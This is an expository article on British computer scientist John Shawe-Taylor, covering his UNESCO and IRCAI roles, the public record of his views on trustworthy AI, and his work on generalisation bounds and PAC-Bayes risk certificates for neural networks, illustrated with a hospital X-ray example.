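# John Shawe-Taylor on trustworthy AI and its foundations in learning theory

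## Who is John Shawe-Taylor, and what has he said about trustworthy AI?

John Shawe-Taylor (born 1953) is a British computer scientist at University College London (UCL). He mainly studies statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when a model fitted to a sample of data will also perform well on new data. He is best known for two textbooks on kernel methods and support vector machines, which were among the leading machine learning techniques before deep neural networks displaced them. He has held the UNESCO Chair in Artificial Intelligence at UCL since 2018, and he directs a research centre in Ljubljana under UNESCO's auspices.

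"Trustworthy AI" is a policy term for AI that is reliable, fair, transparent and accountable enough for people to trust it. Shawe-Taylor has proved theorems about how often a learned model can go wrong, and he has put his name to documents on how governments and companies should handle AI. But he does not seem to have set out a theory of trustworthy AI in any one place. Readers have to piece his view together from an interview, some lectures, technical papers and reports with many co-authors, and some of these sources are much better evidence of his own opinion than others.

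### From neural networks to UNESCO

Shawe-Taylor began as a mathematician, with a doctorate on graph theory at Royal Holloway, University of London. According to the Data Science Summer School's *Speaker Details*, he received the doctorate in 1986, first became a professor in 1996 and moved to the University of Southampton in 2003. He came to UCL in 2006 and headed its computer science department from 2010 to 2019.

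His early papers on machine learning were about neural networks. ML Anthology's *Shawe-Taylor, John*, an index of his conference and journal papers, lists one from 1991 on learning in threshold networks and another from 1995 on sample sizes for a common type of network. In a 2019 interview with Synced, *Humans Don't Realize How Biased They Are*, he recalled that he moved on because researchers did not then understand these networks, or their training, well enough to make them a reliable technology for real applications. It seemed better to develop tools for analysing learning systems and more principled ways of designing them. So reliability was already a reason for his change of direction in the 1990s, well before it appeared in policy documents.

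He turned to support vector machines and kernel methods, which were easier to analyse. A support vector machine sorts examples into two classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two examples are. By working with these scores instead of the raw data, the same machine can draw curved boundaries or sort things that are not lists of numbers. Shawe-Taylor and several colleagues, for example, used kernels on strings of text to classify documents. With Nello Cristianini he wrote *An Introduction to Support Vector Machines* (2000) and *Kernel Methods for Pattern Analysis* (2004), both of which became standard works.

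Shawe-Taylor's UNESCO Chair is a university team that works with UNESCO's backing. He told Synced that the role was "quite open-ended". Orbicom's *UNESCO Chair in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes its mandate as studying how AI can help to meet the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets on matters such as education, health and climate. The mandate also mentions building ethics and human rights into AI. He and his co-chair, María Pérez-Ortiz, set up a master's programme in AI for sustainable development in 2022. She has also co-authored some of his work on performance guarantees, so she works with him on both mathematics and policy.

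The Ljubljana centre is the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence, or IRCAI. The Slovenian government founded it at the Jožef Stefan Institute, the country's largest research institute, and it opened in March 2021. It is a "Category 2" centre, which works under UNESCO's auspices but is not legally part of it. The Slovenian Ministry of Foreign Affairs called it the first and only such centre to focus directly on AI in *Opening of the International Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). According to the UK National Commission for UNESCO's *Chair on Artificial Intelligence at University College London*, the Chair helped to establish it as a coordination point and funding route for projects that apply AI to the development goals. The commission does not list certifying AI systems as safe among the centre's purposes.

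He still held both posts in April 2026, when IRCAI's *Team* page listed him as "Director & UNESCO Chair in AI". The Jožef Stefan Institute's *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence under the auspices of UNESCO* also named him head of the centre.

### Training, error and generalisation

An example helps explain the ideas behind his mathematical work. Suppose a hospital wants a model that flags chest X-rays that may show a tumour. For training data, the developers collect 10,000 past images, each with a radiologist's verdict. A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match the radiologists' verdicts as often as possible. If the model still gets 100 of the 10,000 images wrong, its empirical error, the share of training images it gets wrong, is 1%.

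The patient who comes in tomorrow is not among the 10,000, so the number that matters to her is the true error (also called the risk), the share of mistakes to expect on new images from the same source. Nobody can compute this number, because it depends on the whole distribution of possible cases, which is generally unknown. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) gives this explanation, which is standard in the field.

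In a tutorial at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, Shawe-Taylor and Rivasplata (2018), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, wrote the two quantities like this:

$$R_{\text{in}}(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(h(X_i),Y_i), \qquad R_{\text{out}}(h)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(h(X),Y)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the model, $X_i$ is an image, $Y_i$ is the correct verdict on it and $m$ is the number of images. The loss $\ell$ is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the first formula is the number of mistakes divided by the number of images. The second is the average loss over every image that the source might produce, weighted by how likely each image is. The difference, $R_{\text{out}}(h)-R_{\text{in}}(h)$, is the generalisation gap. Generalisation means performing well on data that were not used in training. A small gap alone does not guarantee this, because a model that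 is wrong on 40% of old images and 40% of new ones has no gap but still performs badly.

The opposite failure, memorising the data, is more tempting. A model could store all 10,000 images with their verdicts and label any new image "no tumour". Its empirical error would be zero. If one new patient in twenty has a tumour, its true error would be 5%, which may sound respectable, but it would miss every tumour among the new patients. A model can therefore score perfectly on past data without having learned anything about tumours. Its average error rate can also hide which mistakes it makes and who suffers from them.

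Developers usually check for memorisation by holding some data back. They might train a model on 8,000 images and count its mistakes on another 2,000. If it gets 60 of those wrong, 3% is a fair estimate of its true error, though a different 2,000 images could easily have given 2.5% or 3.5%. Learning theorists try to replace the estimate with a generalisation bound, a proved upper limit on the true error that holds with a stated probability.

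Both the estimate and the standard bounds rely on the i.i.d. assumption, that all examples come independently from one unchanging source. Shawe-Taylor and Rivasplata listed it among the assumptions of the theory and added that theorists can relax it. It can easily fail in a hospital, where a new scanner or a new group of patients changes the source. Such a difference between the training data and the data in use is called a distribution shift. After the shift, the 3% may be right or badly wrong, and we cannot tell which from the old images alone. Good results on past data are a reason for trust only if there is also some argument that the new cases resemble the old ones.

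### Trustworthy AI as a policy term

Policymakers ask for more than a low error rate. Milne (2023), in *AI, trust and the public*, summarized one common definition, that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical, and both technically and socially robust. This is the definition in the European Union's 2019 guidelines, but other bodies define the term differently.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is the version closest to Shawe-Taylor. UNESCO's member states adopted it in November 2021, but it is not a binding treaty. Its principles include safety and security, fairness and non-discrimination, privacy, human oversight, transparency and explainability, and responsibility and accountability. A hospital that wanted to follow it would have to know how often its X-ray model errs, whether it errs more often for women than for men, whether a doctor can overrule it,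 and who is responsible for a missed tumour. Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is fit for a particular use. A generalisation bound could be part of it. With some extra work, a bound could also cover error rates for separate groups of patients, but it can't establish who is responsible for a missed tumour.

It is hard to tell how much of the Recommendation is Shawe-Taylor's. The UK National Commission for UNESCO credits the Chair with contributing to it and says that he guided this work, but does not say which passages the team influenced or at what stage. GOV.SI's *The launch event of IRCAI* (2021) reports that Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, spoke at the launch of the centre's important role in the drafting and thanked its team for leading the regional consultation on the draft. Praise at a launch may be generous, but leading a consultation is a specific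 task, and there is no reason to doubt that the team did it. Still, it would be a mistake to read the Recommendation as a statement of Shawe-Taylor's views, because many governments negotiated the text.

### The public record

The material that bears on his views, or might seem to, runs as follows.

- December 2018, tutorial. Shawe-Taylor presented the definitions and the later theory, including PAC-Bayes (a family of bounds for a probability distribution over models). Omar Rivasplata, then at UCL and the AI company DeepMind, took the earlier theory and the outlook for deep networks. The slides are good evidence of what he thinks the theory can promise, and no evidence on policy.
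- August 2019, interview. The conversation with Synced, an AI news outlet, is the longest known text in his own words about what AI lacks and whom it should serve. Synced edited it for brevity and clarity. It deserves the most weight of anything here.
- 2019, lectures. He spoke at the Data Science Summer School, and VideoLectures, an archive of academic talks, has a lecture of his on sparsity, the use of models with few active parts, under September of that year. This is technical teaching, useful as background to his methods.
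- 2020 and 2021, institutional talks. The same archive has a talk on AI in education, a presentation of IRCAI's history and its work with UNESCO, and a 13-minute keynote. A director who presents his own centre is speaking partly for the centre, so these count for less.
- September 2022, lecture. At Inria, the French national institute for computer science, he gave a talk on his own, Shawe-Taylor (2022), *Statistical Learning Theory for Modern Machine Learning*. The abstract mentions both the value of the theory for deep networks and "the mismatches between theory and practice". On the limits of the mathematics it bears about as much weight as the 2018 tutorial, and it is more recent.
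- May 2023, opinion article. Baum, Bryson and colleagues (2023), in *From fear to action*, called for governance of AI in place of a pause in its development. Shawe-Taylor is one of 13 authors in alphabetical order. Virginia Dignum coordinated the writing and the idea came from Ricardo Vinuesa. He endorsed the position, but nobody can assign a particular sentence to him.
- March 2024, report on bias. van Niekerk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, in *Challenging Systematic Prejudices*, examined how large language models treat women and girls. He is third of 19 authors, which suggests a larger part than a signature, though IRCAI's *New Report Highlights Urgent Need for Addressing Gender Bias in AI Systems* (2024) announced it without quoting him. The findings are partly his responsibility. The policy advice is collective.
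- 1990 to 2025, technical papers. ML Anthology counts 92 publications. Those that matter most here concern PAC-Bayes, among them a 2021 paper on risk certificates, the numbers that a bound yields for one trained model, and a 2024 paper on bounding several kinds of error at once. A theorem holds whatever its authors believe about policy, so these papers are strong evidence of what he and his colleagues have established and weak evidence of what he would accept as enough for deployment.
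- Undated, short quotations. The UK National Commission's profile quotes him on education, his "blue sky project", and on Humane AI, a European initiative that puts people at the centre of AI research, which he says "characterises my ambition for what AI can deliver for humanity". The words are his own, but they are brief and promotional, and they set no standard that a system could pass or fail.

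It is hard to find an interview with him or a statement of his own on trustworthy AI, in English or Slovenian, from between the 2023 article and 2026. VideoLectures lists a two-hour lecture on kernel methods under July 2024 and two recordings from a programme on classroom teaching under October 2025. In 2025 a conference reprinted the abstract of a paper on "human-AI coevolution" that he had written with 16 others.

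Shawe-Taylor's fullest remarks on the shortcomings of AI date from 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT, and the documents he has signed that discuss large language models all have many authors. Readers can therefore only extrapolate his personal view of today's systems, either from what he said about an earlier generation of deep learning or from what he was willing to sign with others.

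## What does a learning-theory guarantee promise about a trained model?

Shawe-Taylor and Rivasplata began their 2018 tutorial by explaining why a generalisation bound comes with a level of confidence instead of describing the average case. If 1,000 hospitals each collected their own 10,000 X-rays from the same source and ran the same learning algorithm on them, they would get 1,000 different models, whose true errors would scatter around some mean. The mean may interest the algorithm's designer, but each hospital has only one sample, which may be unlucky.

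The tutorial's opening picture plots this scatter for two classifiers, a linear support vector machine and a Parzen window, which labels a new case by a vote of the training cases, with nearer ones counting for more. For each classifier, the picture marks the mean error and the level that the error stays below on 95% of samples. An algorithm with a lower mean error can have a higher 95% level. Suppose algorithm A has a mean error of 5% but goes above 20% on one sample in twenty, while algorithm B has a mean of 6% and goes above 8% just as rarely. A hospital that can train only once has good reason to prefer B despite its higher mean error.

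Learning theorists therefore put limits on the tail of the distribution, where the bad outcomes lie. They choose a small number δ, described in the tutorial as the "probability of being misled by the training set", and prove that the error stays below some limit with probability at least 1 − δ. Such a result is usually called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. It works like a statistical test at the 95% or 99% level. If δ is 0.05, the limit holds for at least 95% of the samples that the hospital might have drawn, but nobody can tell whether the sample it did draw is one of them.

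This seems to be Shawe-Taylor's settled view of what the theory is for. *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning* (Guedj and Shawe-Taylor, 2019) and *An Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory and PAC-Bayesian Analysis* (Shawe-Taylor, 2021) give the argument in nearly the same words, and he used it again in a talk in May 2023.

### First generation: the size of the model class

The 2018 tutorial divides the theory into generations. The first starts from the easiest case, in which the developers fix a model before they look at the data. Each image is then like the toss of a biased coin, and a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how far the share of mistakes can stray from its expected value. With probability at least 1 − δ,

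$$R_{\text{out}}(h)\le R_{\text{in}}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

This covers a held-out test. If a model gets 3% of 2,000 held-out images wrong, its true error is below 5.7% with 95% confidence.

The formula does not apply to the training images, because the algorithm picked the model for doing well on them, and among enough candidates, some will do well by luck. Adding up the chances of being misled by each candidate corrects for this. It replaces $1/\delta$ in the formula with $|H|/\delta$, where $|H|$ is the number of models the algorithm could have chosen. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the allowance for error is 1.2 percentage points for a single fixed model and only 2.9 points for a choice among a million. But a network with a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, is one of $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible models. The allowance is then over 3,000 percentage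 points, which makes the bound vacuous, meaning too weak to be useful.

If the numbers in a model can vary continuously, the class is infinite and counting its models no longer works. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways the models can label a given set of images, which is a finite number even when there are infinitely many models. The VC dimension of a class, named after them, is the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. A linear rule that uses 99 measurements has a VC dimension of 100. For that class and 10,000 images, the tutorial's bound allows a gap of 71 percentage points.

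The constants in that bound are loose, but better proofs could tighten it only so far, because for some data sources a learner that uses this class will probably end up about 10 points worse than the best model in it. The theory is right about the worst case, but real data may not resemble it. Shawe-Taylor and Rivasplata summed up first-generation theory as "right but wrong". Their test case was a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, a common way of scoring similarity. The machine's VC dimension is infinite, so no useful guarantee holds in the worst case, yet it often performs very well.

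### Second generation: margins

Second-generation bounds depend on the data and on the model the algorithm chose. For support vector machines, the key quantity is the margin, the gap between the boundary and the nearest examples. If the margin is wide, the boundary can move a little without changing how it classifies the examples, so the algorithm needs to place it only roughly. A wide margin is also a sign that the data source is easier to learn from than the worst case. Shawe-Taylor helped develop the luckiness framework, a general way of turning such signs into bounds.

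For a Gaussian kernel, the tutorial's limit on the true error is

$$\frac{1}{m\gamma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\xi_i+\frac{4}{\sqrt{m}\,\gamma}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the margin and $\xi_i$ is the amount by which image $i$ falls short of it, or zero if it does not. The VC dimension no longer appears in the formula. If all 10,000 images reach the margin, the limit at 95% confidence is about 12% for a margin of 0.5 and about 44% for a margin of 0.1. These figures assume the margin was fixed in advance; choosing it afterwards raises the limit slightly. The same machine can therefore have a useful guarantee on one problem and a poor one on another, which is closer to how these machines behave in practice.

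### The origin of PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes also belongs to the second generation, and Shawe-Taylor helped to start it. The physicist David MacKay had suggested that "evidence", a score that Bayesian statisticians use to compare models, was linked to generalisation. Shawe-Taylor (2010) says in *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds* that the first formal link came from his own paper with Williamson, *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (1997). Shawe-Taylor and Williamson asked how large a sphere would fit inside the set of models that make no mistakes on the training data. A larger sphere gave a lower limit on the error. This resembles the argument about margins, since in both cases a model is safer if its near neighbours do equally well. But the bound still depended on the number of dimensions.

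McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, gave a more general bound. In the simplest version, the developers give each model $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before they see the data, with the weights summing to 1. The allowance for error depends on $\ln(1/P(h))$, so a model with a higher weight gets a tighter bound. If all the weights are equal, this is the first-generation bound for a finite class. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, proved a version for probability distributions over models, including classes of models with continuous parameters.

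People divide the credit for PAC-Bayes theory differently. Alquier (2021) names the 1997 and 1998 papers together as the original PAC-Bayes bounds, while a biography on the 2019 tutorial's web page credits Shawe-Taylor with initiating the theory. The tutorial lists the 1997 paper as "pre-history" and McAllester's as the "birth". That seems the fairest description, because the general theorem is McAllester's. In his 2010 slides, Shawe-Taylor also credits McAllester with the theorem's first version.

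### The bound, term by term

John Langford and Matthias Seeger introduced the form that Shawe-Taylor now usually presents. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, for all $Q$ at once,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(R_{\text{in}}(Q)\,\|\,R_{\text{out}}(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{m}$$

The developers fix $P$, a distribution over models, before they see the data. $Q$ is the distribution they have after training. For a neural network, $Q$ might be the trained weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) with random noise added to each. The system classifies each X-ray using a new model drawn at random from $Q$. $R_{\text{in}}(Q)$ and $R_{\text{out}}(Q)$ are the empirical and true errors of this randomised system.

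The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far training has moved $Q$ from $P$. It is the average of $\ln(Q(h)/P(h))$ over models $h$ drawn from $Q$. If $P$ spreads its weight evenly over $N$ models and $Q$ puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is $\ln N$. If $P$ and $Q$ are bell curves of width 1 in every direction, and training moves the centre by a distance $\mu$, the divergence is $\mu^2/2$.

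On the left, the small kl is the same measure applied to two error rates:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The quantity $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)$ measures how surprising an observed error rate $q$ would be if the true rate were $p$. For a single fixed model with true error $p$, the chance of seeing an error of $q$ or less on $m$ images is at most $e^{-m\,\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)}$. Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, this bound takes into account that low error rates fluctuate less than rates near 50%. In the held-out test above, using kl would lower the limit from 5.7% to 4.0%.

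The remaining terms come from the proof. For one model, $e^{m\,\mathrm{kl}(R_{\text{in}}(h)\|R_{\text{out}}(h))}$ is large when the model's error on the sample is far from its error on new data. Its average over all possible samples is at most $2\sqrt{m}$. Because $P$ does not depend on the sample, the same limit holds when we also average over models, weighted by $P$. A positive quantity exceeds its average by a factor of $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, so for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of samples, the weighted average over models is at most $2\sqrt{m}/\delta$. A change of measure from $P$ to any other distribution $Q$ adds $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ to the logarithm of this limit, and dividing by $m$ gives the bound.

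Because the last step works for every $Q$ at once, the guarantee still holds if developers study the data, try many distributions and keep the one with the lowest limit. They can even train a model by minimising the limit directly. Shawe-Taylor said in 2021 that learning a predictor and certifying its performance interact, and this is one way they do.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 images, the randomised model gets 2% of them wrong, the divergence is 200 and δ is 0.05. The logarithm in the bound is $\ln(200/0.05)$, or about 8.3, so the right-hand side is 208.3 divided by 10,000, or 0.0208. The upper limit on the true error is the largest $p$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(0.02\|p)$ is no more than 0.0208. A numerical search gives about 6.3%.

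A simpler form of the bound avoids the search. Because $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)$ is at least $2(q-p)^2$, the true error is also below

$$R_{\text{in}}(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{2m}}$$

This gives 12.2%, nearly twice as much, from the same data. *On generalisation and learning* (Guedj, 2026) cites a proof that, for errors between 0 and 1, no other way of comparing the two rates can improve on kl by more than a logarithmic term.

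The table shows how the limit changes with the divergence when everything else stays the same.

| KL divergence | Right-hand side | Limit by exact inversion | Limit by the square-root form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0008 | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| 200 | 0.0208 | 6.3% | 12.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.2008 | 24.1% | 33.7% |
| 20,000 | 2.0008 | 88% | 102% |

In the last row the guarantee is useless, although the model still gets only 2% of the images wrong. It may be an excellent model, but the theorem gives no way to distinguish it from one that has memorised the data. With the bell curves described above, a divergence of 200 means that training moved the centre by 20 units, and a divergence of 20,000 means 200 units. The confidence level affects the guarantee much less than the divergence does. Raising it from 95% to 99.9% in the second row adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the error bound.

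The divergence can easily become too large for neural networks, because training moves so many weights. This problem was the subject of the tutorial's "next generation". One idea is that some networks sit in a wide basin, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the error. $Q$ can then be broad, which keeps it closer to $P$. Another idea uses stability, meaning that changing one training example barely changes the trained model. $P$ can then be centred on the average result of training on many random samples. Nobody can compute this average, but a proof can bound how far any one result is likely to lie from it. In his 2023 talk, Shawe-Taylor still concluded that theorists had yet to capture many aspects of deep learning.

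### What the promise depends on

The hospital's 6.3% applies to one measure of error, called the loss, which someone has to choose. The theorem works for any loss between 0 and 1, but if the loss counts a missed tumour and a false alarm equally, the result gives no separate limit for missed tumours.

The guarantee also depends on the i.i.d. assumption. Guedj and Shawe-Taylor called generalisation bounds a "safety check" that covers performance on "any unseen data", which is too broad unless the new data come from the same source as the old. Shawe-Taylor was more exact in 2023, when he pointed to the step in the proof that treats mistakes as independent coin tosses and said that the kl bound is no longer valid without it. Other bounds do not need the assumption, but they have drawbacks. The 2019 tutorial includes one by Pierre Alquier and Guedj in which the allowance for error grows quickly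 as the required confidence rises. In the simplest case, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence makes the allowance about seven times as large. The bound also contains a quantity that depends on the unknown source of the data.

Another condition is that the guarantee covers the randomised system. A hospital that submitted the same X-ray twice might get two different verdicts, which few hospitals would accept. Taking a weighted vote of all the models in $Q$ removes the randomness. When the vote is wrong, models with at least half of the total weight must be wrong too, so the error of the vote is at most twice that of the randomised system. In the example this gives a limit of 12.5%. For a linear support vector machine, the model at the centre of $Q$ always agrees with the vote, so the doubled limit applies to the ordinary, non-random machine. This argument does not generally work for neural networks,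 because a network with the central weights need not agree with the vote.

Finally, the developers must choose $P$ without using the data that they put into the bound. The proof requires nothing else of $P$. PAC-Bayes borrows the words "prior" and "posterior" from Bayesian statistics, where a prior expresses what someone believes before seeing the evidence, and Bayes' rule combines it with the data to give a posterior. If a Bayesian prior is badly wrong, the conclusions can be wrong too. In PAC-Bayes, $P$ does not have to describe anyone's beliefs or the way the data arose, and $Q$ does not have to come from Bayes' rule. Shawe-Taylor noted in 2010 that a poor choice of $P$ can weaken the bound but cannot make it invalid. If two teams train the same model and one has a divergence of 200 while the other has 20,000, both guarantees are valid, but only the first team's is useful.

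Developers therefore have a strong reason to look for a good $P$, and they can use part of the data to find it as long as they compute the bound on the rest. Shawe-Taylor's talks include results for support vector machines on five standard datasets. On one, a set of handwritten digits, a $P$ chosen without any data gave an upper limit of 17.5% on the error. Learning $P$ from some of the examples lowered the limit to 10.7%, and also adapting the algorithm and the shape of $P$ lowered it to 4.7%. The error on test data was then 0.9%. Across the five datasets, the best limits were on average a little under three times the test error, which the slides describe as "remarkably tight". For choosing a machine's settings, the bounds were about as good as cross-validation, the usual method of repeated tests on held-out data, and the loosest bound worked best.

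## How tight are such guarantees for neural networks and language models?

Until 2017, nobody seems to have computed a useful bound for a neural network with more weights than training examples. First-generation bounds depend on the VC dimension, which for neural networks is usually at least as large as the number of weights. Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so a first layer of only 72 units has 56,448 weights. That exceeds the 55,000 images left for training when developers set aside 5,000 for validation, so the bound is already vacuous.

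Dziugaite and Roy (2017) show in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* why better constants would not have helped. They trained a network with 600 hidden units to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and it got 0.1% of the training images and 1.8% of the test images wrong. They then trained the same kind of network on random labels. It memorised them with a training error of 0.7% and got 50.8% of the test images wrong. A bound that depends only on the type of network, the sample size and the training error must hold for both runs, so it must allow a gap of about 50 percentage points even for the network trained on the true labels.

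Dziugaite and Roy got round this by measuring how much noise a trained network can tolerate. They put a bell curve around each trained weight to form $Q$, and centred $P$ on the weights' random initial values, which do not depend on the data. Then they used gradient descent to adjust the curves' centres and widths to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. Wider curves reduce the bound's penalty for the difference between $Q$ and $P$, but too much noise causes mistakes. John Langford and Rich Caruana had tried a similar idea in 2001 on networks with two hidden units.

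For six networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, the upper bounds on the true error were between 16% and 22%, at 96.5% confidence. The error on held-out data was about 3%, so the bounds were at least five times too high, though still far below the error rate of guessing. For the network trained on random labels, the KL divergence was over 200,000, compared with 5,000 to 9,000 for the others, and the bound was vacuous. The divergence therefore distinguished learning from memorising, which network size could not do.

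### Tighter risk certificates

Much of the remaining slack came from $P$. A network with random weights cannot read digits, so training has to move $Q$ far from $P$. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020, published in a journal in 2021), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues instead learned $P$ from part of the data.

On MNIST, they first trained an ordinary network on half of the 60,000 training images and used its weights as the centre of $P$. They started $Q$ from the same weights and trained it on all 60,000 images by minimising a bound. To compute the risk certificate, they counted mistakes only on the half they had not used to choose $P$. $Q$ may depend on those images because the theorem holds for every $Q$ at once. Nobody can calculate the average error of the networks in $Q$ exactly, so they estimated it from 150,000 networks drawn at random and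 added a small allowance for sampling error.

They also changed the training objective. Dziugaite and Roy had minimised the square-root form of the bound, which is loose when errors are rare. The new "quadratic" objective uses the inequality $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\ge (p-q)^2/(2p)$, which is tighter whenever the true error is below 25%. The table gives results for this objective on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. All the certificates hold with 96.5% confidence.

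| Data and network | How they chose $P$ | Risk certificate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | random weights | 31.6% | 9.2% |
| MNIST, fully connected | learned on 50% of the data | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 layers | random weights | 21.7% | 5.1% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 layers | learned on 50% | 1.55% | 1.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | learned on 50% | 30.3% | 24.5% |
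| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | learned on 70% | 25.0% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | learned on 50% | 21.7% | 16.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | learned on 70% | 18.1% | 14.6% |

The tightest CIFAR-10 certificate, 16.7% for a test error of 14.8%, came from the older square-root objective. On the fully connected MNIST network, the best earlier certificate was 21%, for a test error of 12%. Guedj reports that learning $P$ had a similar effect on another kind of network, lowering the bound from 18.6% to 3.3% on the task of separating low digits from high ones.

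These numbers are impressive, but they are mostly due to the learned $P$. In the four-layer MNIST network, the centre of $P$ already had a test error of 1.04%, and training on the bound did not change it. The certificate is therefore close to what an ordinary test would have given. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report a training error of 1.27% for this network. If a fixed network had that error rate on 30,000 fresh images, a standard test-set bound would be about 1.4%. On CIFAR-10, training on the bound helped more, lowering the error of the nine-layer network by up to two percentage points.

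A network with a lower certificate can also make more mistakes. With random weights as the centre of $P$, training with the divergence penalty reduced to a tenth produced a four-layer network with a test error of 1.5% and a certificate of 36%. The network in the table had a certificate of 21.7% but made over three times as many mistakes. Within a single training method, however, lower certificates generally went with lower test errors across more than 600 runs with different settings, so developers could use the certificate to choose settings without a validation set. Choosing among even 42 million combinations of settings would add only about 0.0006 to the right-hand side of the bound.

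Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues called their methods "promising examples of self-certified learning" and wrote that a stronger claim would need tests on many more datasets and architectures, or a theory of which problems allow tight certificates. They also noted that better networks for CIFAR-10 already existed, trained with techniques they had left out to keep the method simple.

### Is a held-out test set better?

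A developer with plenty of data can instead compute a bound from held-out test examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, the true error is at most about 3.9 percentage points above the observed error with 1,000 held-out examples, and 1.2 points above it with 10,000. This test-set bound works for any network, including an ordinary non-random one, and requires no choice of $P$. However, the held-out examples can't be used for training, which matters most when data is scarce.

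In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues compared the two approaches on four public datasets of 3,751 to 11,183 examples. One group of networks used all the data for both training and certification, while the other held back 10% as a test set. They then repeated the comparison after deleting more and more of the data, up to 98%.

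On the full datasets, the self-certified networks were competitive with the test-set bounds but not clearly better. They gained an advantage once at least three-quarters of the data had been removed. On the two smallest datasets, which then had only 92 and 75 examples, the test-set bounds rose to between 70% and 80%, while the PAC-Bayes certificates stayed below 20% on one (filtering spam) and below 50% on the other (predicting biological responses to molecules). Holding out a tenth of 92 examples gives a test set of nine, and even a perfect score on nine examples only rules out error rates above 31% at the confidence level used.

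That makes the test-set bound a rather weak baseline. The self-certified method computed its certificate on between 20% and 50% of the data, depending on which split worked best, while the test-set bound used 10%. This difference may explain some of the self-certified method's advantage. The researchers acknowledged that the size of the test set could affect the results, but said that holding out 20% gave similar results. A fairer comparison would use the best split for each method.

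Their finding also conflicts with one by Andrew Foong and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that PAC-Bayes bounds could at most match test-set bounds on small samples. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggested that the results differed because they had trained networks on real data, whereas Foong's group had used artificial data with one-dimensional inputs and searched for learning algorithms suited to each bound. Both results may be right, because if holding back data for testing makes the network worse, a self-certified network can have a better guarantee even when the PAC-Bayes bound is no tighter than the test-set bound for the same network.

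Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues concluded that self-certified learning "can be claimed to have been achieved in the small data regime". That is a bit strong for results from four datasets and one small type of network. They also said that the method's main practical drawback is computing time. Each weight needs a width as well as a centre, training on the bound is slower, and certification requires many random draws. They hoped that certificates could help to set performance standards for governing machine learning, which is the most direct link between Shawe-Taylor's mathematics and his policy work. Such a certificate might be useful to a regulator with a small medical dataset, but a regulator with 100,000 spare examples would do better to test the model on them.

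### Different mistakes, different costs

All these certificates limit a single error rate, although a false alarm leads to another scan and a missed tumour may cost a life. Adams, Shawe-Taylor and Guedj (2022), in *Controlling Multiple Errors Simultaneously with a PAC-Bayes Bound*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2024, let the developers divide all outcomes into $M$ types, such as correct answers, false alarms and missed tumours. If $q_j$ is the share of outcomes of type $j$ in the sample and $p_j$ is its true probability, the bound limits

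$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} q_j\ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

This is the KL divergence between the observed and the true mix of outcomes. With two types, right and wrong, it reduces to the kl in the earlier bound. The right-hand side has the same form as before, except that the logarithmic term grows with the number of types.

With this limit, the hospital can find the worst mix of outcomes still allowed, whatever weight it gives each type of error. Suppose it counts a missed tumour as three false alarms today, and decides next year that ten would be more accurate. It can calculate the new limit on the average weighted error without retraining the model or lowering the confidence level. An ordinary bound on a weighted error would cover only the weights chosen in advance.

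Adams and colleagues tried this on photographs of skin lesions, counting a missed cancer as a loss of 3 and a false alarm as a loss of 1. On the 5,860 images used for certification, the randomised network missed about 1,170 cancers and raised about 86 false alarms. Its average loss was 0.61 per image, and the certified limit was 0.84, at 94% confidence, where the maximum possible loss is 3. Much of the gap arose because they estimated the network's errors from a limited number of random draws. With unlimited draws, the same formulas would give a limit of about 0.69.

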